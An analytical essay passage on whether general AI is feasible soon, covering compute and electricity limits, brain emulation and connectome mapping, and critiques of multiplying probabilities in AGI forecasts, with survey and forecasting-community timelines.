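Fu also argued that companies had trained the models of 2025 on old hardware, and that nobody had yet seen what clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips could produce. Nesov's dates fit this, since the Blackwell systems came out in 2024 but companies only built them on a gigawatt scale in 2026. Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The model's results suggest that Fu was right to expect more from the new clusters, though better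 training methods may explain most of the improvement.

Performance per dollar did not peak in 2018, contrary to Dettmers's claim. In 2020 Carlsmith listed Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, at about $10,000 for up to 10^14 FLOPS. Huang priced Blackwell chips at $30,000 to $40,000, and one of them, the B200, is more than twenty times as fast as the V100 on 16-bit numbers. The B200 therefore does about six times as much arithmetic per dollar, without counting any gain from using numbers with fewer bits. Dettmers is right about memory, though, because memory bandwidth rose only about ninefold.

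He also thought companies with huge data centres were under threat, because small companies such as Moonshot were reaching the frontier with far fewer resources. Epoch AI's capability index partly supports him. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025, when Google's best model scored 154. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147 that April, so Moonshot was at least seven months behind, apparently because it had less hardware.

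Fu and Dettmers disagreed less about AI's usefulness. Fu's essay pointed out that models were already helping people write the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, he said AI agents had become good enough even for this work, which he considered among the hardest kinds of programming. Dettmers agreed that people should use agents or be left behind. If models can write such code, they can also help recover some of the idle capacity that Fu described.

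### Does thinking depend on the material?

Paul Thagard made a more basic version of the objection in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022). Many philosophers believe in substrate independence, the idea that thinking doesn't depend on any particular material, much as the same chess program can run on very different computers. Thagard argued that real information processing takes energy, and that the amount depends on the material. A computer made of water pipes could run a language model in theory, but it would be extremely slow, and nobody could supply the energy to pump the water. He concluded that substrate independence can't be used to show that AI is feasible.

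In *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?*, Poczobut contrasts Thagard with David Chalmers, who thinks consciousness depends on the brain's abstract causal organisation, which many materials could share. Someone with Chalmers's view can accept everything Thagard says about energy and reply that energy affects a system's running cost and speed, but not whether the system is a mind.

Thagard is right that something possible in principle may not be feasible. But to rule out silicon, he would need to show that it takes more energy than people can provide, and it doesn't appear to. Even 10^21 FLOPS, which Carlsmith thinks is very probably more than enough, would take 440 megawatts with chips running at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts for its computers. If the chips ran at 20% of full speed,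 reaching 10^21 FLOPS would take 2.2 gigawatts, which is more than any single site had but not an impossible amount.

Thagard also suggests that a computer simulation of thinking may not be conscious, "just as simulations of ocean waves are not wet". That could be true of consciousness, but the comparison doesn't work for intelligence, because a proof written by a computer is still a proof.

### Prices, chips and electricity in 2026

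Energy and hardware can still make a system too expensive to use, but the cost of a given result has been falling quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 every year. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. If the average rate continued, a result that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years. This is compatible with Dettmers's claim that progress keeps getting more expensive, because he was writing about improving the best models, while these figures are for matching what models can already do.

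The supply of computing power is still growing, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Power stations and grids grow much more slowly than chip sales. The International Energy Agency's 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects that, under governments' stated policies, the electricity used by the world's data centres will rise from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 1,000 in 2030, or about 16% a year. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Growth is limited by delays in connecting to the grid and by shortages of memory, power equipment and chip-packaging capacity. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data-centre capacity than the grids can now support, and some of those projects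 will never go ahead.

The two trends can't both continue until 2030. If the computing power of the chips sold grew 2.5-fold a year for five years, it would rise nearly a hundredfold. Between the V100 and the B200, computing per watt improved by about 27% a year. At that rate, the chips sold in 2030 would need about thirty times as much electricity as those sold in 2025, while the agency expects the total electricity use of all data centres to double. Unless efficiency improves much faster, the growth in computing has to slow down.

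### How much a slowdown would cost

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in computing growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by METR's "time horizon", the time a human would need to do the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing that companies used for research also grew exponentially.

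In their model, the time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the quality of the methods, and methods improve through experiments that need computation too. They derive a simple rule:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing

Here c is a constant that Whitfill and colleagues estimate from past data. If computing grows half as fast, the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven. They then applied OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which the growth of computing slows from about 2028. Under those forecasts, models that succeed at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Models that succeed 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years.

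To check the rule, they looked at two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with one method at several sizes. The time horizon grew roughly as a power of the training computation, though it levelled off somewhat in the largest models. Dettmers's claim that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources is right when progress is measured by a model's error in predicting text. In these data, however, exponential growth in computing produced exponential growth in the time horizon.

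The forecast could easily be too pessimistic. It assumes that only computing limits research, so better ideas from human or AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips. It also assumes that the time horizon grew at a constant rate, whereas Epoch AI points to a 40% acceleration in October 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. If better methods caused that acceleration without needing much more computing, a chip shortage would delay progress less than the model predicts.

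It could also be too optimistic, because OpenAI's spending forecasts depend on the money, chips and electricity being available. But even a worse slowdown would delay month-long tasks but still allow them, because in this model progress stops only if computing stops growing.

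## Would copying the brain avoid these obstacles?

A brain is a general intelligence whose parts already work together. Somebody who copied one would not have to search for a design or decide how memory should connect to planning, and might need very little theory of intelligence. Brain emulation therefore appeals to people who think building AI from scratch requires too large a search. Kosoy suspected that the brain contains a module too hard to redesign, and copying would avoid that obstacle as well.

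Robin Hanson, the economist who came up with the five-locks example, compares building general intelligence in silicon to moving an old program to a new computer. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he describes two ways of doing this. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one. Or she can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program without understanding it. Hanson wants to use an emulator to run the software in a human brain. In *What Would Happen If We Upload Our Brains to Computers?*, he says that writing software as smart as people might take centuries at past rates of progress. That estimate looks far too long in 2026, but the comparison with emulators doesn't depend on it.

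### Scan, interpret, simulate

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which also has to reproduce the internal process behind them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If you asked the model about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer could remember it.

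The first step is to scan the brain. A laboratory preserves a dead brain chemically, cuts it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photographs each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, or roughly 10^21 blocks of that size. At one byte per block, the images would fill a billion one-terabyte drives. Compression could greatly reduce this, since AI methods have shrunk some datasets of this kind by a factor of up to 128.

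Next, software has to trace every neuron through the pictures from slice to slice, find the synapses, and estimate each cell's type and its effect on its neighbours. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome.

In the last step, a computer simulates the neurons and at least a rough body and surroundings for them to interact with. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. Finer levels need more computation but less theory. Most workshop participants expected level 4, 5 or 6 to be enough. A level 4 model tracks when each neuron fires and the state of its synapses. Level 5 adds electrical currents, and level 6 adds chemical concentrations.

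This plan assumes that finer details stop mattering below some scale. An emulator of an old games console, for example, can reproduce its bits and ignore the currents in its transistors. But a simulation of a turbulent fluid can't ignore tiny swirls, because they affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence in this respect. Hanson gives a reason for optimism in *Allen & Greaves On Ems*. He argues that brains evolved to process signals and could not do so reliably unless the signals were mostly insulated from everything else going on in the tissue.

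If a fairly simple model of each neuron is enough, the hardware to simulate a human brain already exists. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOPS and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At those rates, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need about 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOPS and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. Between 12 and 150 of Nvidia's B200 chips could do that arithmetic at full speed, but holding the data would take 7,000 to 13,000 chips. They would draw up to 13 megawatts, which is expensive for one brain, but a company that trains on 100,000 chips could easily afford it.

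A German team showed that the JUPITER supercomputer could run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, as many as the human cerebral cortex has. But nobody has mapped the cortex's connections in any person, so the network matches the cortex in size but not in wiring. The physicist Thomas Nowotny said that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain" (quoted in Tangermann, *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*).

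### How far the maps have got

The first complete connectome, of the one-millimetre worm *C. elegans*, was published in 1986 after 15 years of work. A connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 50 million synapses, followed in 2024. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that people spent 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing. In 2025 an American project called MICrONS published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with 523 million synapses, but people had checked only a small fraction of its neurons.

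The largest complete map so far covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the map in September 2026 and said that modelling the human brain's 86 billion neurons "remains out of reach". The table shows how far current maps are from that goal.

| Map | Neurons | How many times more neurons a human brain has |
|---|---|---|
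| *C. elegans*, 1986 | 300 | 290 million |
| Half of a fly's brain, 2020 | 25,000 | 3.4 million |
| Whole brain of a female fly, 2024 | 140,000 | 610,000 |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 2025 | 120,000 | 720,000 |
| Central nervous system of a male fly, 2026 | 166,000 | 520,000 |

MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the mapping took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. At the same labour per neuron, mapping a human brain would take 23 million years of work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron fell from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

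But these costs are falling fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons could take 17 years and that checking the results would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that three recent inventions could reduce this to about five years and $100 million. One swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that cheaper light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. Another gives each neuron its own colour, and the third is an AI system that traces neurons with far fewer mistakes. That is $1.43 per neuron, or about $120 billion for a human brain, though nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

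The largest brain map doubled in size about every 2.2 years between 2020 and 2026. It needs another 19 doublings to reach the size of a human brain, which would take until the late 2060s at that pace, or until about 2110 at the slower average pace since 1986. Both dates are crude extrapolations, and a finished map would not yet be a working emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human emulation a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away.

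Stanford University announced a quicker project in November 2026, which aims to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. Training a model on recordings has more in common with building AI from scratch than with copying a brain neuron by neuron.

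### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, who proposed the complexity brake, thought copying the brain would run into it too. They claimed that in hundreds of attempts to link simulated neurons together, the simulations worked only when the researchers already knew a great deal about what the neurons were for, how their connections changed and how groups of them handled information.

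Hanson replied that people need to understand a system only if they want to leave some of its details out. Anyone can play a film without understanding it, because the recording contains enough detail. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) similarly argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand, and that brain scans were improving exponentially.

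Engineers can build cameras and microphones to record a film because they know what eyes and ears can detect. Nobody knows yet what a brain scan has to record. An electron microscope shows where the synapses are but very little about how strong each one is, which receptors it has or how readily the neuron fires. Sharper pictures of dead tissue would not fully solve this. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves accept that emulation requires some understanding of function, if only to recognise which data matter.

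The worm shows how much wiring diagrams can leave out. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for 40 years, but no simulation yet does everything a worm does. OpenWorm, a community project running since 2011, can reproduce basic crawling but not learning or navigating by smell. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in great detail and steers a virtual body along a realistic zigzag path. Its makers checked only five of those neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the rest by grouping similar cells.

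In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues measured the worm's signals directly by activating neurons one at a time with light and watching the others respond, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapse. These chemicals include more than 300 neuropeptides, which no simulation yet accounts for. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

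This counts against the idea that a wiring diagram is enough. It supports Allen and Greaves less strongly, because the worm's modellers mainly lack measurements of individual cells, rather than a theory of how a worm thinks. A systematic effort could probably supply many of those measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so progress is slow partly because the field is small.

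Fruit flies have gone better than Allen and Greaves would lead one to expect. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated nearly the whole adult brain with an extremely simple model. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses the charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. All the neurons have the same settings. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

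w × sⱼ × Nᵢⱼ

Here Nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses between neurons i and j, and sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. The team found w, a single constant for the entire brain, by trial and error. Even so, the model predicted real circuits for feeding and grooming.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body with 87 joints. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the fly follows a taste to food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and eats. The software passes signals from the body to the brain and back every 15 milliseconds.

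The simulated brain controls less of the fly's behavior than a video suggests. A real fly sends commands to its body through more than 1,000 neurons, but the simulation reads only a handful of them. The engineers chose by hand how much each of these affects speed or turning. Separate controllers, trained to walk by imitating real flies, move the legs. What the simulated fly sees has almost no effect on what it does. The model also lacks hunger and learning. Eon Systems acknowledges these limits and doesn't claim that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

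After the male fly's connectome came out, people online used it to "play" video games. Mineault looked at the code behind several of these demonstrations and found that most did not run the full loop from senses to movement. In some, people had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, so the connectome itself hardly mattered. Mineault also points out that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does, whereas mammals depend far more on learning. Success with the fly may therefore carry over poorly to people. If so, an emulator would have to read a person's skills and memories from the strengths of some 100 trillion synapses.

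Recording a living brain would help fill the gaps, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, even in the worm. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. Eth argued in 2017 that human emulation is therefore unlikely without nanoscale sensors that could monitor the inside of synapses in a living brain, and no such sensors exist.

To get round this, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest recording, stimulating and mapping the same small animals completely, learning from them how a cell's structure predicts its behaviour, and applying that rule to larger brains that researchers can only scan. This might work, but it means fitting a model to data and hoping that it generalises, a problem that AI built from scratch also faces. Recordings alone often can't determine the model's correct settings, because many different settings can produce the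 same activity.

### Chips like neurons, and neurons on chips

Some engineers copy the brain's parts without copying any particular brain. In a neuromorphic chip, the artificial neurons send brief pulses and do nothing between them, which saves energy. The chip also stores data next to the circuits that process it, so it spends less time and power moving data. Intel's 2024 Hala Point system has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. Reaching 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 of these systems and 2 megawatts. That's several times less power than the B200s would need for an emulation, but still 100,000 times as much as a brain uses.

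Such chips address only the hardware obstacle. Engineers still have to find a network worth running on them, and pulses make that network harder to train. A neuron either fires or doesn't, so a small change in a weight often has no effect on the output, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Engineers get around this by treating the jump from not firing to firing as smooth during training, but the leading models still run on conventional chips.

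Living neurons don't need to be simulated. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simple version of the video game *Pong*. Some electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the cells' firing moved the paddle. The cells received a regular, predictable signal after a hit and random noise after a miss. The rallies got longer within five minutes of play.

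Neurons in a dish can adapt to a task, but a human brain has about 100,000 times as many, in an arrangement that a flat layer of cells lacks. Growing more cells would not produce that arrangement, so engineers would again have to find a design. They would also lose one of software's main advantages, which is that it is easy to copy. A company can copy a trained model onto a thousand chips in minutes, but the cells in each dish have to be trained separately, and they eventually die.

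### Copying the method instead of the cells

In Eth's comparison, every route needs computing hardware. From-scratch AI otherwise needs only AI research, while brain-inspired AI needs neuroscience. Emulation needs the most hardware, along with neuroscience and nanoscale probes. The neuroscience it needs is an accurate account of the brain's details rather than its principles, whereas designers of brain-inspired AI need the principles but can fill any gaps with their own algorithms.

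Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that finding the principles would save a great deal of computation. He argues in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that if the brain runs some learning algorithm on neurons, engineers should estimate the computing needed to run the same algorithm directly on chips. Estimates for a human-level machine often start instead from the computing needed to simulate neurons, which Byrnes considers the wrong comparison. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take vastly longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the multiplication.

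Byrnes's other example is a ring of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity around the ring repeatedly. A programmer could replace it with one line of code, y = sin(ωt + φ). At the rates given above for mouse neurons, simulating the ring would take 9 to 120 million FLOPS. Computing the sine a thousand times a second takes perhaps 20,000 FLOPS, which is hundreds or thousands of times less.

The argument is sound but limited. An engineer can use the shortcut only after working out what the neurons compute, and emulation was attractive mainly because nobody would have to do that. Byrnes also assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks and simple enough for people to understand, though he says he doesn't fully believe this. If it were true, he thinks training a transformative AI might plausibly cost less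 than $10 million.

Successful AI has borrowed a few principles from the brain. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one particular place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers modeled on the two types of cell, and the convolutional networks that later learned to classify photographs developed from the same idea.

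Reward learning came from psychologists' experiments on animals more than from neuroscience. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned the results into a method in which a program learns from its surprises:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the reward the program expects from a situation onwards, r is the reward it has just received, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and δ is the surprise. The program adjusts V(now) in proportion to δ. Suppose a bell always comes before juice. At first the juice is the surprise, but after practice the program expects the juice and the surprise comes at the bell. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that dopamine-releasing cells in monkeys' brains behave in much the same way, so in this case AI helped to explain the brain.

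Other essential ingredients of language models have no known counterpart in the brain. There is no good evidence that brains learn by gradient descent, and no one modelled the Transformer on a circuit of nerve cells. Language models also don't send pulses as nerve cells do. They can still prove theorems, so engineers didn't need to copy the brain closely for at least that kind of thinking.

Copying the brain therefore replaces most of these obstacles with others. It removes the need to search for a design, and the parts of a faithful copy would fit together. But it requires measuring 86 billion neurons, finding out which of their properties matter, and estimating trillions of values that no scan shows. Simulating the brain also takes more computing power than running the same algorithm directly. And a faithful copy has to meet a stricter standard than general intelligence requires, because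 a machine can be good at mathematics without thinking like any particular person.

Copying the brain looked more attractive in 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that emulation had a well-defined goal, while nobody could measure how far AI was from success. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists clear milestones as an advantage of emulation, and notes that emulation has its own bottlenecks, so a stall in deep learning would not necessarily stop it. That is a good reason to keep it as a fallback, but the two routes are no longer very separate, because people trying to copy the brain now depend on the from-scratch methods that copying was supposed to make unnecessary. They use neural networks to trace the neurons in today's connectomes, and increasingly use gradient descent to fit the values they can't measure.

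## Does multiplying the obstacles show that general AI is unlikely soon?

Someone who thinks engineers could overcome each obstacle may still doubt that they will overcome all of them in time. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten things that all have to go right, estimated how likely each was, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%. Despite this low estimate, Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, told a critic that he and Allyn-Feuer were "very bullish on AI progress".

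### Ten conditions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a demanding definition of transformative AGI from Open Philanthropy, the foundation whose essay contest they had entered. Under this definition, AGI must be able to do nearly all human work, including physical jobs such as teaching children to swim, at human cost or less.

| Condition, to be met by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
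| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the work | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
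| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Only the top five rows are about engineering. Their probabilities multiply to about 1%, while those for the five disruptions multiply to 38%, so nearly all of the pessimism comes from the engineering estimates.

With ten conditions, modest changes in the individual probabilities greatly change their product. The figures in the table average about 58% (the geometric mean, which is the right average for a product). If they averaged 79%, the result would be 10%, and if they averaged 93%, it would be 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that reaching even 10% required probabilities that felt unreasonably high.

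### When multiplying misleads

Suppose a project faces five hurdles and has a 50% chance at each. Whether it succeeds depends heavily on how the hurdles are related.

| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The hurdles have nothing to do with one another | 3% |
| Clearing each hurdle raises the chance at the next one to 80% | 20% |
| Each hurdle has two separate ways past it, each with a 50% chance | 24% |
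| With equal odds, all five are easy (90% each) or all five are hard (10% each) | 30% |
| Only the total matters, so a surplus in one place makes up for a shortfall in another | 50% |

All of these relationships are plausible for AI. Heavy investment pays for chips, robots and research at once. A model that writes good software speeds up work on robots. And if one learning method fails, another may work.

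The last row comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long critique of the paper. He compared its method to giving the sum of five random quantities a 1 in 32 chance of being above average, on the grounds that each of the five has to be above average. Suppose AGI has to become 100 times cheaper to run, and a forecaster expects a tenfold gain from software and a tenfold gain from chips. If software delivers a fiftyfold gain, chips need to deliver only a twofold gain, but a forecaster who multiplied the chances of two tenfold gains would count that outcome as a failure.

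Sanders replied that the ten figures are conditional, meaning that each is the chance of one step succeeding given that the earlier steps have succeeded. This is a good answer to some of the objections, because the chance that A and B both happen is always the chance of A times the chance of B given A, however closely the two are connected. When another commenter pointed out that the steps were correlated, Sanders agreed that several were "massively correlated" and said that the 46% for chips would have been much lower without the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded.

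But it is hard to make figures conditional enough. In the example where the hurdles are all easy or all hard, the correct conditional figures are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, because each success is evidence that the project is an easy one. Few forecasters who started at 50% would raise their estimates that far. Critics call the failure to do so the multiple-stage fallacy. The usual example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. One famous miss doesn't discredit the method, but Christiano doubted that it would do well on historical cases generally.

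Conditional probabilities also don't help when a condition isn't necessary. Multiplying them then gives the probability of only one route to AGI, and the probabilities of the other routes have to be added. Christiano thought that learning faster than people was an unnecessary condition. People can do research after about 20 years of experience, so a system that learned exactly as they do but ran ten times as fast would need about two years.

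Christiano raised a similar problem about the disruptions. Sanders explained that the 70% for wars is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, and that most wars would not delay it that long. Christiano replied that this makes war a reason to expect AGI somewhat later, and that a forecaster could just as well list reasons to expect it sooner. The figures for disruptions also depend on when the engineering is expected to succeed. Sanders said they were low partly because he expected AGI, if it came at all, to come near the deadline, when even a short delay would push it past 2043. A forecaster who expects AGI earlier should therefore use higher figures.

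### The engineering conditions in 2026

**Algorithms.** Sanders wrote in 2023 that the field clearly lacked the algorithms and data for AGI. Christiano answered that this could not be judged without naming a computing budget, since more computation can often make up for a worse algorithm. Another commenter estimated that, with 10^50 FLOP, the methods of 2023 would have an 80% chance of producing AGI and those of 2013 a 50% chance. No one will ever have that much computation, but Anthropic trained Claude with a tiny fraction of it, and Understanding AI reported that a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The 60% estimate now looks too low, although nobody has met the condition, and the clearest gap is in learning that lasts.

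**Fast learning.** Sanders pointed out that cars can't learn to drive the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go, because simulated roads are imperfect and real collisions are expensive. Cars were learning more slowly than teenagers despite enormous investment. Christiano thought that running many copies in parallel would solve most of this. If a system needs 10,000 one-hour rounds of practice, with thousands of copies practising in each, training takes a little over a year.

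Both were partly right. Models now practise mathematics and programming this way, and it works extremely well in those fields. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they took more than a decade to reach that point. Household robots still fail at most dishes.

The condition on running costs had the lowest probability, and it has changed the most. On Christiano's reading, the paper put the brain's useful computing at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS, at least a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's main range. Matching even 10^20 would take 44,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at full speed, and renting them would cost far more than $25 an hour. Christiano objected that AI already matched people at many visual tasks with millions of times less computing than such estimates imply.

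For work at a computer, the prices support him. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated in spring 2026 that AI could do an hour-long coding task for $0.30, while a person would charge $30. An older Nvidia chip, the H100, rented for about $2 an hour and could run roughly ten workers at the level of GPT-5, so each worker cost about 20 cents an hour. Physical work was far more expensive in the robot-arm test with the three bottles, where GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $200 an hour even with the better control tools.

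**Robots.** Sanders argued that robot bodies would not be good enough for most jobs even with a human-level mind in control. He pointed out that many people would willingly operate robots remotely for very low pay, yet hardly any company employs them to do it. This is a clever test because it separates the body from the software. Christiano replied that a better mind can compensate for a worse body. The 60% estimate still looks reasonable, since language models still can't get a humanoid's fingers to grip a box.

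**Chips and power.** Todd estimated that the world's AI computing is equivalent to about 100 million workers with GPT-5's abilities. The world has around 3.6 billion workers, so doing nearly all their work would take about 36 times as much computing, even if GPT-5's abilities were enough. At the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, reaching that would take about four years. Limited electricity will probably make it take longer, but 2043 is much more than four years away.

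If a forecaster now gives the algorithms 90%, fast learning 80% and running costs 80%, and keeps the other seven figures from 2023, the product rises fifteenfold, from 0.4% to 6%. Dropping the robot requirement raises it to 10%. The revised figures are not careful estimates, but they show that the original answer is too sensitive to three guesses to be relied on heavily.

Leaving out the robots changes the question, and many people use "AGI" to mean something less demanding than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues covers only thinking, and OpenAI's covers "most" economically valuable work. Sanders said the pair would have given higher odds for AI as smart as people, or for AI that more than doubled the world's output. So quoting their 0.4% as the chance of AGI in general is a mistake.

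### Forecasts that have come due, and some that haven't

In 2011 Allen and Greaves expected their complexity brake to keep human-level AI from arriving by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, they considered three ways to get the software (understanding the brain, duplicating it, and building an equivalent from scratch) and judged each unlikely. But only one has to succeed, so the overall chance can be much higher than the chance of each. If each had an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 49%. They could answer that the brake applies to all three, so the three are likely to fail together. 2045 is still 19 years away, but their supporting claim that AI research wasn't improving exponentially has held up poorly, given how fast the computation needed for a given result has fallen.

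Surveyed researchers have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, if science continued undisrupted. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of such forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that in 2022 researchers did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. It could do so by 2024 at the latest. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

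The same survey shows how unreliable these answers are. Some researchers were asked about occupations instead of tasks. AI Impacts defines full automation of labour as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is only a bundle of tasks, but this forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. It passed 10% in 2037, though, so even this later forecast gives a probability for 2043 more than 25 times as high as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do. Part of the difference is that the survey question covered only feasibility, and didn't require anyone to build enough chips and robots.

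In a 2025 survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a judgement about one method, though people often cite it as a vote against AGI arriving soon. Since then, models have improved a great deal through better data and training on solved problems, with fairly modest growth in the computation used to train them. AGI could therefore come sooner than the 76% expect, even if they are right about scaling.

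Forecasts of general AI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, have moved both earlier and later. In 2020, the median forecast was 50 years away. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the date for a weaker version had moved about 25 years earlier, to January 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, by February 2026 the forecast for the stronger version was a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, with both dates two years later than they had been a year before. The question requires skill with robots, which may help explain the later dates, but it doesn't require a system to carry out long projects by itself. Those forecasts came before GPT-6 Astra.

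The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its members moved their dates later during 2025. Newspapers covered the change widely, and the group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors. The forecasters then moved their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.

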